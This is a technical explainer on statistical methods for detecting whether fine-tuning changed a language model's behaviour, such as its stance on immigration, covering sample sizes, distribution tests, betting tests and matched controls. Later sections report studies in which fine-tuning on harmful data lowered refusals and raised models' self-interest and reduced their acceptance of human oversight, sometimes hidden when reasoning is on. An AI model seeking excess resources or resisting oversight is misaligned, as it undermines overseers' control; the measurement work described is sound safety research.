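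Estimating $\omega$ from a pilot requires subtracting the reply noise from the variance of the observed differences. With five replies per question from each model, that variance would be 0.077 in the running example, of which 0.067 is reply noise and only 0.010 reflects true differences in the shift. If the company forgot to subtract the reply noise, it would conclude that it needed at least 670 questions even with unlimited replies, when the true minimum is 87. Wang found that without this correction, the estimated question noise on one mathematics test was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

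A small pilot also gives only a rough estimate of the final sample size. If the company estimates from a pilot of 30 questions, with ten replies each, that it needs 380 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 240 to 690. It would be prudent to plan for more than 380.

The pilot is even less useful for estimating the shift itself, because the standard error would be about 3.8 points. The company should set $\delta$ to the smallest shift that would matter to it, not to the shift measured in the pilot.

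When a design combines several wordings, several judges, unequal topic weights and refusals, no simple formula covers all of it. The company can instead simulate the study:

1. Invent a set of questions whose levels of support and shifts vary as much as the pilot suggests, with an average shift of three points.
2. Generate replies to them, including the effects of wording, the judges' errors and the refusals.
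3. Analyse the invented data exactly as it plans to analyse the real data.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The share of runs that detect a shift is the power.
5. Repeat everything with an average shift of zero. About 5% of the runs should still report a shift, and if many more do, the analysis is faulty.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that offers both approaches, with a formula for independent replies and a simulation for models that tend to do poorly on the same questions. The simulation represents this tendency with a single number, which Chandrahas calls only indicative, so the company would need its own program for a design with several judges.

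### When there are few questions

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, which describes averages well when there are many independent questions. Wang considers it adequate above about 100 questions. Thousands of replies to ten questions don't meet this condition, because the company still has only ten independent differences.

With only five or ten questions, the standard error is a rough estimate and is often too small by chance. If the differences follow a bell-shaped curve, a company that uses the 1.96 threshold will raise a false alarm about 8% of the time with ten questions and 12% with five, instead of the intended 5%. Replacing 1.96 with a larger value from the t-distribution (2.26 for ten questions) fixes this, but only if the curve is bell-shaped. One question on which support jumps by 60 points can distort the calculation.

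An exact sign-flip test avoids the normal approximation. If training had no effect, each question's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore recomputes the average difference for every possible combination of signs and counts how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Chandrahas's library does this for up to 12 questions, which have 4,096 combinations, and samples combinations at random for larger studies.

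Exact tests can't make up for having too few questions, though. Five questions allow only 32 combinations of shift directions, so even if all five shift the same way, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or about 0.06. However many replies the company collected to those five questions, it couldn't report a significant shift at the 5% level.

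## What if the change does not show in the average?

Training can change a model's replies a great deal without moving their average stance. Suppose a judge scores each reply from −2 (strongly for stricter immigration rules) to +2 (strongly for looser ones), and half the questions concern work visas and half concern asylum. The table gives the histogram of scores for a baseline model and two trained models. One trained model has polarised, while the other has moved towards looser rules on work visas and stricter ones on asylum.

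| Replies | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, either topic | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| Polarised, either topic | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Diverging, work visas | 5% | 15% | 35% | 25% | 20% | +0.4 |
| Diverging, asylum | 20% | 25% | 35% | 15% | 5% | −0.4 |
| Diverging, both topics | 12.5% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 12.5% | 0 |

Polarisation flattens the histogram, because half of the neutral replies have moved to the ends. Divergence hardly changes the combined histogram, although each topic's histogram now leans to one side. In the extreme case, training could swap the two topics' histograms without changing the combined one. The company therefore needs to compare whole distributions, topic by topic.

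### Permutation tests and the maximum mean discrepancy

Suppose the company asks both models the same question four times. The baseline model gives four neutral replies, and the trained model gives two supportive and two opposed, so the average stance is zero for both.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much more the replies of one model resemble each other than they resemble the other model's replies:

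$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}\,k(y_0,y_0')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y_1,y_1')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y_0,y_1).$$

Here $y_0$ and $y_0'$ are two replies from the baseline model, $y_1$ and $y_1'$ are two from the trained model, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two replies are. In this example, $k$ is 1 if two replies take the same stance and 0 if they don't. All six pairs of baseline replies match, two of the six pairs of trained replies match, and none of the 16 pairs with one reply from each model match. The MMD is therefore 1 + 1/3 − 0 = 1.33.

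A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a value this large. If training had no effect, any four of the eight replies could equally well carry the label "baseline". Of the 70 ways to assign that label, only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped give an MMD of at least 1.33, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With more replies, software tries a few thousand random divisions instead of all of them. With more questions, it shuffles the replies within each question so that differences between questions don't add noise.

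### Model Equality Testing and its successors

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used the MMD to check whether companies that sell access to an open-weight model serve it unaltered. Its kernel compares two replies only if they answer the same prompt, and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If each word were one token, "firms need more workers" and "firms need fewer workers" would match in three positions out of four. "Today firms need more workers" would not match the first sentence at any position, because the extra word shifts every other word by one position.

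The test used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten replies per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. It had a median power of 77.4% against models that had a hidden watermark in their text or whose parameters were stored less precisely to save money. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was trained on computer code and tested on Wikipedia passages. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models.

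Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends the letter "x" and compares the log probabilities of the first token of the reply. The test detected a single step of fine-tuning. Given one altered and one unaltered model, it gave the altered one the higher score 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

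Many services don't reveal log probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. Suppose two tokens have equal raw scores and a change in the model raises one score by 0.02. At temperature 1, that token's probability goes from 50% to 50.5%, which is practically undetectable. At temperature 0.01, it goes from 50% to 88%. To find such prompts, they send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. For most of the services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

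*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that takes only one reply per prompt from a service and ranks it among replies from a reference copy of the model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The company could rank stance scores in the same way, breaking ties at random. If the trained model had polarised, its ranks would cluster at the lowest and highest values.

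Extreme sensitivity is a drawback when some differences are legitimate. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) points out that honest providers choose their own temperatures and add their own instructions, so an audit has to tolerate these differences. Versions of the MMD and rank tests adapted to do so had no power to detect a service that sent 10% of 200 requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* first adjusts for a general change in temperature, then counts the individual replies that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to write. It detected 10% substitution with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Counting outliers could also help the company if training changed a few replies drastically and left the rest unchanged.

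### Comparing the meaning of replies

Two replies can share a meaning but few words. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, can test the effect of a change to either the prompt or the model. To compare two models on one prompt, it works as follows:

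1. Collect the same number of replies from each model, say ten.
2. Calculate the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of baseline replies (45 pairs), and of every pair with one reply from each model (100 pairs). The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.
3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This is the effect size.
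4. Shuffle the replies between the models many times and repeat steps 2 and 3, to find how often chance produces an equally large divergence.

The shuffling has to use the replies and not the similarities, because similarities that involve the same reply are related.

A significant result means the replies differ in something the embedding captures. Rauba and colleagues note that a non-significant result doesn't show that the models' replies have the same distribution. An embedding may also be a poor measure of stance. "The country should admit more workers" and "the country should not admit more workers" are about the same subject and use nearly the same words, so their embeddings may well be close.

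### Why a test for any difference is not enough

A tiny p-value from a test for any difference between two models is not evidence of a shift in worldview. The company already knows that its models differ, because it trained one of them, and a sufficiently sensitive test will confirm this whether or not the training changed the replies about immigration. If the assistant now opens with "Thanks for reaching out!", a token-by-token comparison will find a large difference even if the rest of each reply is identical. Shorter replies or less precise arithmetic can have the same effect.

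A large difference in outputs doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in accuracy either. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of services that ran the same Llama model and found that the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies on programming problems. Some pairs had a large MMD but almost the same accuracy, often because both services failed at nearly every problem in different ways.

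To support a claim about worldview, the company can keep the permutation test but apply it to stance or framing labels instead of raw text. If $k$ is 1 for matching labels and 0 otherwise, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' shares of each label. For the polarised model in the opening table, this is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.06. For the diverging model, it is 0.004 when the topics are combined into one histogram but 0.02 within each topic, so comparing replies within topics makes the change much easier to detect.

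Arnold and Lörch (2025) connect the two approaches in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, a study of abrupt changes during fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. They compare the distributions of a model's replies at different points in training to find where behaviour changes fastest. They then have a judge model score the replies on properties described in plain English, such as alignment or verbosity, and calculate how much of the total change each property captures. If verbosity captured 60% of the change in the company's assistant and stance on immigration captured 2%, the company would know that training had mainly made the assistant terser. The percentages need not add up to 100, because properties can overlap.

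The behaviour of their models changed later in training than the peak in the gradient norm suggested. The gradient norm is a common measure of how strongly training pushes on the parameters. The company therefore can't rely on training statistics to decide when to test. It should save copies of the model throughout training and question several of them.

### Betting against the claim that nothing changed

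All the tests so far assume that the company fixes the number of replies in advance. But it may want to check the results after every batch and stop once they are clear. With an ordinary test, this produces too many false alarms. If nothing has changed and the company tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, it will report a shift about 19% of the time.

Behavioural shift auditing, the method of Richter and colleagues, allows such checks. It imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the two models' scores differ:

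1. Both models answer a new prompt, and a scoring function gives each reply a number from 0 to 1. Call the baseline model's score $b_t$ and the trained model's $b'_t$.
2. A small neural network, $\phi_{t-1}$, has learned from earlier prompts which scores are typical of which model. It gives positive values to scores typical of the baseline model and negative values to scores typical of the trained one, always between −½ and ½.
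3. The gambler's wealth $W$ is multiplied by the betting score:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

4. If the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is $20 at the 5% level, the test stops and reports a change.
5. Otherwise, the network learns from the new scores too, and the test continues with the next prompt.

For the polarised model, leaving out the tolerance $\epsilon$ for now, suppose the network has learned to give −0.2 to extreme scores and +0.2 to all others. The wealth grows by 40% when the baseline reply is moderate and the trained model's reply is extreme, shrinks by 40% when the reverse is true, and stays the same when both replies are of the same kind. If the replies are independent, the wealth grows 32% of the time and shrinks 12% of the time. At that rate, the gambler reaches $20 after about 65 prompts on average, although the two models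 have the same average stance.

If training changed nothing, the bets are fair, because the network places them before it sees the new scores. If 100 gamblers each start with $1 in a fair game and stop if they reach $20, they have $100 between them on average at any time. So on average, at most five of them can have reached $20. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often anyone checks, so the company can look at the results after every batch and stop whenever it likes, and the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

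When the tolerance $\epsilon$ is above zero, dividing by $e^\epsilon$ reduces the payoff of every bet, so the wealth tends to grow only if the difference is large enough to outweigh that reduction. If the score is yes or no, a tolerance of 0.03 allows any shift of up to three percentage points. Failing to reach $20 doesn't prove that the shift is within the tolerance. Proving that requires an equivalence test.

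Richter and colleagues set the tolerance for a test of translation quality to the difference that adding examples to the prompt made to a model's translations. For a small Llama model, the tolerance was 0.0072, and the test detected a switch to a better translator within 100 samples in nearly every run. For a larger one, examples made much more difference, so the tolerance was 0.0604. The test then failed to detect a switch in up to 600 samples, although the other model's average translation score was about 50% higher. A company that set its tolerance by how much rewording changes the replies could miss a three-point shift in the same way.

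In their main experiments, which used a toxicity score, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on unsafe replies and saved ten versions of each during training. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When both sets of replies came from the same model, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and describing code. Every resulting model was more toxic than the original, and one was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. At low tolerances, the test detected all five models every time.

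They also compared their test with an ordinary one repeated after every batch. The ordinary test raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs (two out of 24) for two of the three models. With so few false alarms, the theory is a better reason than this experiment to avoid repeating ordinary tests.

**Use on stance.** No published study appears to apply the method to political stance. The mathematics allows it, since a stance score can run from 0 to 1 just as a toxicity score can, but there are three difficulties.

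Small shifts take a lot of data to detect. In the running example, with one reply per question from each model, a gambler who knew the best bet from the start would need about 2,300 questions on average to detect the rise from 40% to 43%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows the same pattern in an audit of model substitution. A betting test needed about 28 queries on average to detect that 30% of replies came from a different-sized model in the same family. When the replacement was instead the same model at another temperature, the test detected the change within 200 queries in less than 1% of runs.

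The network also receives only the scores, not the topics. If work visas and asylum swapped histograms, the combined distribution of scores would stay the same and the gambler would win nothing. The company would have to run a separate bet on each topic to detect the swap.

Finally, the gambler can profit just as much from a change in the judge as from a change in the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) checks for this with a second betting test on a fixed set of replies that people have already labelled. The current judge keeps rescoring these replies. Because the replies never change, the gap between its scores and the human labels can widen only if the judge changes. This test won't detect a judge that has stayed the same but misreads the trained model's new style.

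### Letting a model look for differences

A stance score detects only changes in stance. To find changes they did not anticipate, researchers can have a language model read replies from both models, propose differences in plain English, and test the proposals. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach for text in general.

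*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after a change. It divides the prompts into two sets. A language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from one set and describes a difference between the two models. A blinded test on the other set then checks whether the description distinguishes the two models' replies.

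The fresh prompts are essential because a proposed difference that is pure chance still has a 2% probability of fitting at least 15 of 20 pairs. A model that considers 100 such differences will find about two that look convincing. Suppose the proposed difference is that the trained model mentions employers earlier. The company could show a judge 500 new pairs of replies to fresh prompts, in random order, and ask which reply in each pair mentions employers earlier. If the judge picks the trained model's reply in 290 pairs, or 58%, the p-value is about 0.0004, and the company can believe the difference is real.

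*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two methods of generating proposals about how two models differ, using 1,000 real user prompts and another 500 held back for evaluation. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences in each pair of replies, software groups similar ones, and the model summarises each group. The other method runs the replies through a separate model and identifies which of its internal features respond more often to one model's text. The simpler method was competitive with the other.

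In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) combine the search with betting. As texts arrive in a continuous stream, a language model keeps generating yes/no questions to bet on. In one experiment, they raised the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambiance from 52% to 88%. The model learned to generate a question about whether a review mentions ambiance, and the method detected the change faster than methods that bet on embeddings.

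They also studied a real update to a system that drafts clinical notes. The questions showed that doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or cut unnecessary text, which agreed with the doctors' own reports. Betting on embeddings detected this update faster, probably because the update changed so much at once. Their guarantee is also weaker than Ville's inequality, because it only limits how often false alarms occur on average. A monitor that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm.

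These searches are good at finding consistent habits, such as a new greeting or a tidier structure, but they will probably miss a small shift in stance. In 20 pairs of replies, a shift of three percentage points is less than one extra supportive reply, too few for a reader to notice. Few real user prompts are political, which makes the shift even harder to find. A company worried about its model's stance on immigration should run the search on immigration prompts and treat the results as candidates for a larger study, not as evidence that nothing changed.

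### Testing many issues at once

Testing each topic separately reveals changes that cancel out in the average, but it also produces more false alarms. If the company tests all 212 issues in *IssueBench* at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect about 11 significant results by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, here 212, so an issue needs a p-value below 0.00024. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real shifts. A less strict alternative controls the false discovery rate, the average share of reported shifts that are false. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $i$ with $0.05\,i/212$. The company then reports every issue up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

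| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00024 | Report | Report |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.00047 | – | Report |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.00071 | – | Report |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.00094 | – | Report |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 0.00118 | – | – |

In this example, the issue at rank 4 is the last one to pass. The issue at rank 2 misses its own threshold, but the company still reports it because the issue at rank 4 passes. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

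If the company only wants to know whether *any* topic has shifted, it can combine the evidence across topics instead. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies how to do this with a separate bet on each topic. Each bet can go in either direction, so a rise on work visas and a fall on asylum both make money.

| Rule at the 5% level | Every topic has $1.50 | One topic has $300, the others $0.50 |
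|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni: largest must reach $200 | $1.50, no alarm | $300, **alarm** |
| Average must reach $20 | $1.50, no alarm | $30.45, **alarm** |
| Product must reach $20 | $57.67, **alarm** | $0.59, no alarm |

Multiplying the topics' results together works best when many topics have shifted a little, and averaging them works best when only one or two have shifted a lot. Bharti and colleagues construct a test that performs well in both situations. None of these methods can identify which topics have shifted. Multiplying also requires the topics' data to be independent.

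Significance tests also exaggerate, because an issue is more likely to pass if chance has inflated its estimate. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each topic's estimate towards the average of all topics:

$$\tilde\Delta_h=\bar\Delta+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}_h^2}\,(\hat\Delta_h-\bar\Delta).$$

Here $\hat\Delta_h$ is the measured shift on topic $h$, $\text{SE}_h$ is its standard error, $\bar\Delta$ is the average shift, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true shifts across topics. Pooling moves a less precise measurement further toward the average. If the average shift is zero, $\tau$ is 4 points, and the company measures +13 points on work visas, the pooled estimate is +5.1 points when the standard error is 5 points and +10.4 points when it is 2 points.

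The company can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance. If the measured shifts on 20 topics have a standard deviation of 6.4 points and each has a standard error of 5, then $\tau^2$ is about 41 − 25 = 16, so $\tau$ is about 4 points. A chi-squared test for variation beyond sampling noise gives a statistic of 19 × 41 / 25 ≈ 31, compared with about 19 expected from noise alone (p ≈ 0.04). This is some evidence that training shifted the model's views in different directions on different topics, even though the average shift is zero.

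Partial pooling distorts the estimate for a topic that is exceptional. If work visas were the only contested subject in the training data, there is little reason to pull the estimate for that topic towards the rest, and the company should publish the unpooled figure beside the pooled one.

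## How can one tell that the training caused the change?

Suppose the company has asked enough questions to be confident that its two models differ by about three points. It suspects that the cause is a small group of transcripts in which its agents help customers who are applying for work visas. Several other things could have produced the same difference, and each needs its own control.

| Possible cause | Control |
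|---|---|
| Fine-tuning as such, on any text | Matched control: a model trained the same way on data without the suspect transcripts |
| The random seed | Several training runs of each kind |
| Chance in the sampled replies | Null test: two samples from the same model |
| The server | All models run in the same session |
| The sampling settings | The same temperature, instructions and reasoning setting for every model |
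| A changed judge | One frozen judge that scores all the replies together |

### The matched control

A comparison with the baseline model measures everything the training did. Let $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_c$ be the shares of replies that favour looser rules in the baseline model, the trained model and the matched control. Then

$$S_1-S_0=(S_1-S_c)+(S_c-S_0).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the visa transcripts, and the second is the effect of the rest of the training.

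| Baseline | Matched control | Trained | Due to the visa transcripts | Due to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 43% | +3 | 0 |
| 40% | 42% | 43% | +1 | +2 |
| 40% | 43% | 43% | 0 | +3 |

Without the second column, the company couldn't tell these cases apart.

To build the control, the company should replace the visa transcripts with others of similar length and tone. Deleting them would also reduce the amount of training, which can by itself affect the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that changing the volume of training text changed a model's measured behaviour.

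*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) shows how a matched control can prevent a mistaken explanation. Terry trained a copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites. The copy's answers to nine political questions then differed sharply from the baseline model's. For example, on a scale from 0 to 9, the baseline model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5, while the southern copy often answered 0. Terry also trained another copy to prefer teams from coastal states, and its answers were similar to the southern copy's. Without that second copy, someone might have looked for an explanation in Southern politics. Neither copy leaned clearly liberal or conservative. Both may have learned to voice opinions, which the baseline model usually denied having, or they may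 have become less coherent.

In a 2025 paper on the Political Compass Test, Kamal and colleagues compared neutral and political training data more systematically. For each of four tasks, they chose one neutral and one political dataset, such as film reviews and news articles for classification. Both kinds of data moved the test scores, though the researchers had expected only the political data to do so. Averaged over the four models and the test's two scales, the neutral data produced a significant change in 81% of tasks and the political data in 75%. Training on mathematics problems moved Llama 3's economic score by 3.2 points on a scale from −10 to 10, while training on political questions and answers moved it by 0.4.

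They conclude that the political content of the data makes no difference, but their own tables cast doubt on this. When they compared the politically trained and neutrally trained models directly, 25 of the 30 differences were significant, and in ten of the 30 the two datasets had moved the score in opposite directions. Counting how often each dataset changed a score would not show these differences.

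Even the 25 differences don't prove that content matters, because each dataset had only one training run. The researchers tried three seeds on one dataset, but compared only the quality of the summaries. They judged the variation small, although Falcon scored 0.20 on one quality measure with one seed and 0.46 and 0.48 with the others.

Studies that compare only a baseline model with a politically trained one can show that the training moved the scores, but not that the political content did, because training on film reviews might have moved them too.

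The cause of a change is easier to identify when the training datasets are closely matched. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. GPT-4.1 models trained on the right-leaning answers moved to the right on most other topics, such as criminal justice, and those trained on the left-leaning ones moved to the left. Since the questions and tone were the same, the slant of the answers is the best explanation. Replies to prompts unrelated to ideology, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

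The models trained on balanced answers also ended up to the right of the baseline. Comparing the other models only with the baseline would therefore exaggerate the effect of a right-leaning slant and understate that of a left-leaning one.

If the company has no suitable replacement transcripts, it can train a copy of the baseline model on that model's own answers to the same customers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used this control with a small Llama model and two general-purpose datasets. Training on the original, harmless answers made the model comply with many more harmful requests, but training on its own answers had much less effect, so the fine-tuning process itself was not the main cause. This control is less precise than a matched one, because it removes the agents' tone and format along with their views on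 visas.

### Chance in the training run

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report spending weeks interpreting differences that may have been due to chance. They were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek and had built several training sets to improve the test scores. Eventually they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. Some behaviour was much more stable. For example, all three models reasoned in Greek.

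Fraser and colleagues trained five models for each combination of baseline model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning still increased harmfulness substantially in every combination, so a single run would have been enough to detect the increase but not to measure its size reliably.

If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds and $\delta$ is the difference to detect, the number of training runs of each kind is roughly

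$$n=2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

For 80% power to detect a three-point effect of the visa transcripts, the company would need about seven trained models and seven matched controls if $\sigma$ were 2 points. If $\sigma$ were 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, it would need about 34 of each. These figures are slightly too low because the company has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs. They also leave out the error in measuring each model. Asking each model more questions reduces only this measurement error.

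By contrast, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* treats the result of a single run as a reasonable estimate, after repeating one fine-tune five times with different random samples of documents. That check covered only one setting on one model, with an earlier version of the training method, so the company should do a few repeat runs of its own before deciding how many it needs.

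Whether the developer needs training runs with several seeds depends on its question. If it only wants to know how the model it is about to release differs from the old one, testing that one model is enough, whatever its seed. To attribute the difference to the visa transcripts, it has to show that models trained with them tend to differ from models trained without them.

The effect may also depend on the baseline model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two models on each other's instruction data, with three seeds for every combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Biases are not stances, but the result suggests that the same transcripts could affect the company's baseline model differently next year.

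### The server, the settings and the judge

In a null test, the company draws two samples of replies from one model and analyses them as if they came from two different models. The true shift is zero, so about 5% of such tests should give a false alarm. If many more do, the company's 95% confidence intervals are too narrow.

A null test compares two samples from the same training run, so it can't show how much results vary between training seeds. The samples also share a style, so a judge that misreads the trained model's new tone would still pass.

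To rule out the server as the cause, the company should run all the models in the same session and interleave their requests. If it needs several sessions, it should include the baseline model in each one. A change in the baseline's score between sessions suggests that the set-up has changed. These precautions are especially important with a hosted model, because, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, providers may replace a model without changing its name. They may also replace a hosted judge this way.

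A difference in sampling temperature is hard to correct for afterwards because its effect varies between models. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

### Kaplan's study of known doses

Kaplan combined most of these controls in a study dated October 2026. The study measures dispositions such as self-interest, defined as a model's tendency to seek more resources, access or autonomy than its task requires.

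Kaplan fine-tuned two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before replying unless the user switches this off, and Llama 3.1 8B, which always replies directly. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions with answers. The answers were all correct in the 0% set and all subtly harmful in the 100% set. For the sets in between, Kaplan replaced some of the correct answers with harmful answers to the same questions. The amount of training stayed the same, so the 0% model is a matched control for all the others.

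The main test had 30 questions in six wordings for each of two traits, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. Kaplan chose these traits because they moved most in a preliminary run, and so wrote new questions for the main study. The precaution was sensible, as the effect of the 100% dose on self-interest fell from about 18 points in the preliminary run to 12 with the new questions.

**Null tests.** Every model answered every question twice. For self-interest, 2 of the 40 null tests gave a false alarm, which matches the expected 5%. But with so few tests, this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The smallest shift the design could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 points.

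With reasoning on, the original Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests. The matched control (the 0% model), trained only on correct advice, refused 79%, and the 100% model refused 62%. Comparing the 100% model only with the original would have attributed the whole 25-point drop to the harmful advice, although about a third of it had appeared with correct advice alone. That smaller drop was within the noise, but with reasoning off, correct advice alone cut Qwen's refusals by 31 points.

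The next table shows how much less often each model gave the unselfish answer at each dose than at the 0% dose. The last column is a reading of Qwen's internal state, as a percentage of the reading at the 100% dose.

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Internal reading, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
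| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

An effect that grows steadily with the dose is good evidence that the training caused it, because a quirk of one training run or one server is unlikely to produce that pattern. With reasoning on, however, the same Qwen models seemed almost unaffected until the harmful share reached 90%. At 75%, the measured shift was about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 with it off.

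The small differences with reasoning on are less certain than they look, because Kaplan ran these doses on different server instances from the 0% model. The original model's score varied by up to 3 points between instances, which is as large as the shift the company is looking for. The comparisons with reasoning off, and those for Llama, don't have this problem.

Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of the original Qwen model, without training it. Self-interest changed by less than a point. This is only weak evidence that the training caused the change, because reasoning was on and could have hidden an effect here too.

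### Why reasoning might hide a shift

Kaplan considers three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- **The training contained no reasoning.** It may have changed mainly how Qwen answers directly. In support of this, 256 tokens of meaningless filler in place of the reasoning appeared to reduce the shift at the 75% dose from 23 points to 15, although this result is uncertain.
- **Reasoning lets the original safety training reassert itself.** The same amount of Qwen's own reasoning reduced the shift to 5 points, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter as well.
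- **There was little room to move.** Reasoning raised the share of unselfish answers in every model, and differences shrink as that share approaches 100%. This can't explain the disappearance of a 30-point shift.

Qwen doesn't seem to have been concealing selfish aims, because it reasoned selfishly and then gave an unselfish answer in fewer than 2% of replies. Researchers could test the first explanation directly by adding reasoning to the training examples and checking whether the shift still disappears.

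The same controls apply to worldview with little change. The company can run null tests, train a matched control and vary the number of visa transcripts. It can't reuse Kaplan's numbers, however, because Kaplan's questions have an answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute, and Qwen gave it about 95% of the time with reasoning on. An assistant that supports looser rules in 40% of its replies will vary more from reply to reply. Kaplan's doses were also far stronger than a few transcripts about visas.

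Nobody knows yet whether reasoning would hide a shift in stance. If the first explanation is right, it might, because customer-service transcripts don't contain reasoning either. The second explanation gives less reason to expect this, unless the developer also trained the model to stay balanced on politics. The company should test the model with and without reasoning, and give most weight to the setting its customers use.

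The study also tested only two models, both small, and most doses had a single training run, so the sudden change at 90% could be partly due to the random seed. Kaplan repeated the comparison with risky and prudent financial advice, but a different model had written the prudent answers. Writing style may therefore explain some of the difference between those two fine-tunes, a risk with any control whose text comes from another source.

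### Evidence from inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Kaplan took the internal readings with a published method that compares the activations for replies that show a trait, such as power-seeking, with those for replies that don't. The difference defines a direction, and the reading is how far fine-tuning has moved the model's activations along it, averaged over 115 prompts.

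The readings rose with the dose of harmful content even when Qwen's answers, with reasoning on, did not shift. This warning was correct, since the shift appeared in the answers when reasoning was switched off. But the readings also moved after harmless training. Training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, although it made the model's answers no more selfish.

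A company that built a direction for "favours looser immigration rules" could have the same problem. If the example replies in favour of looser rules were also friendlier, friendly transcripts would move the reading even if the model's stance had not changed. The company should compare the reading with a matched control's, as it would for replies.

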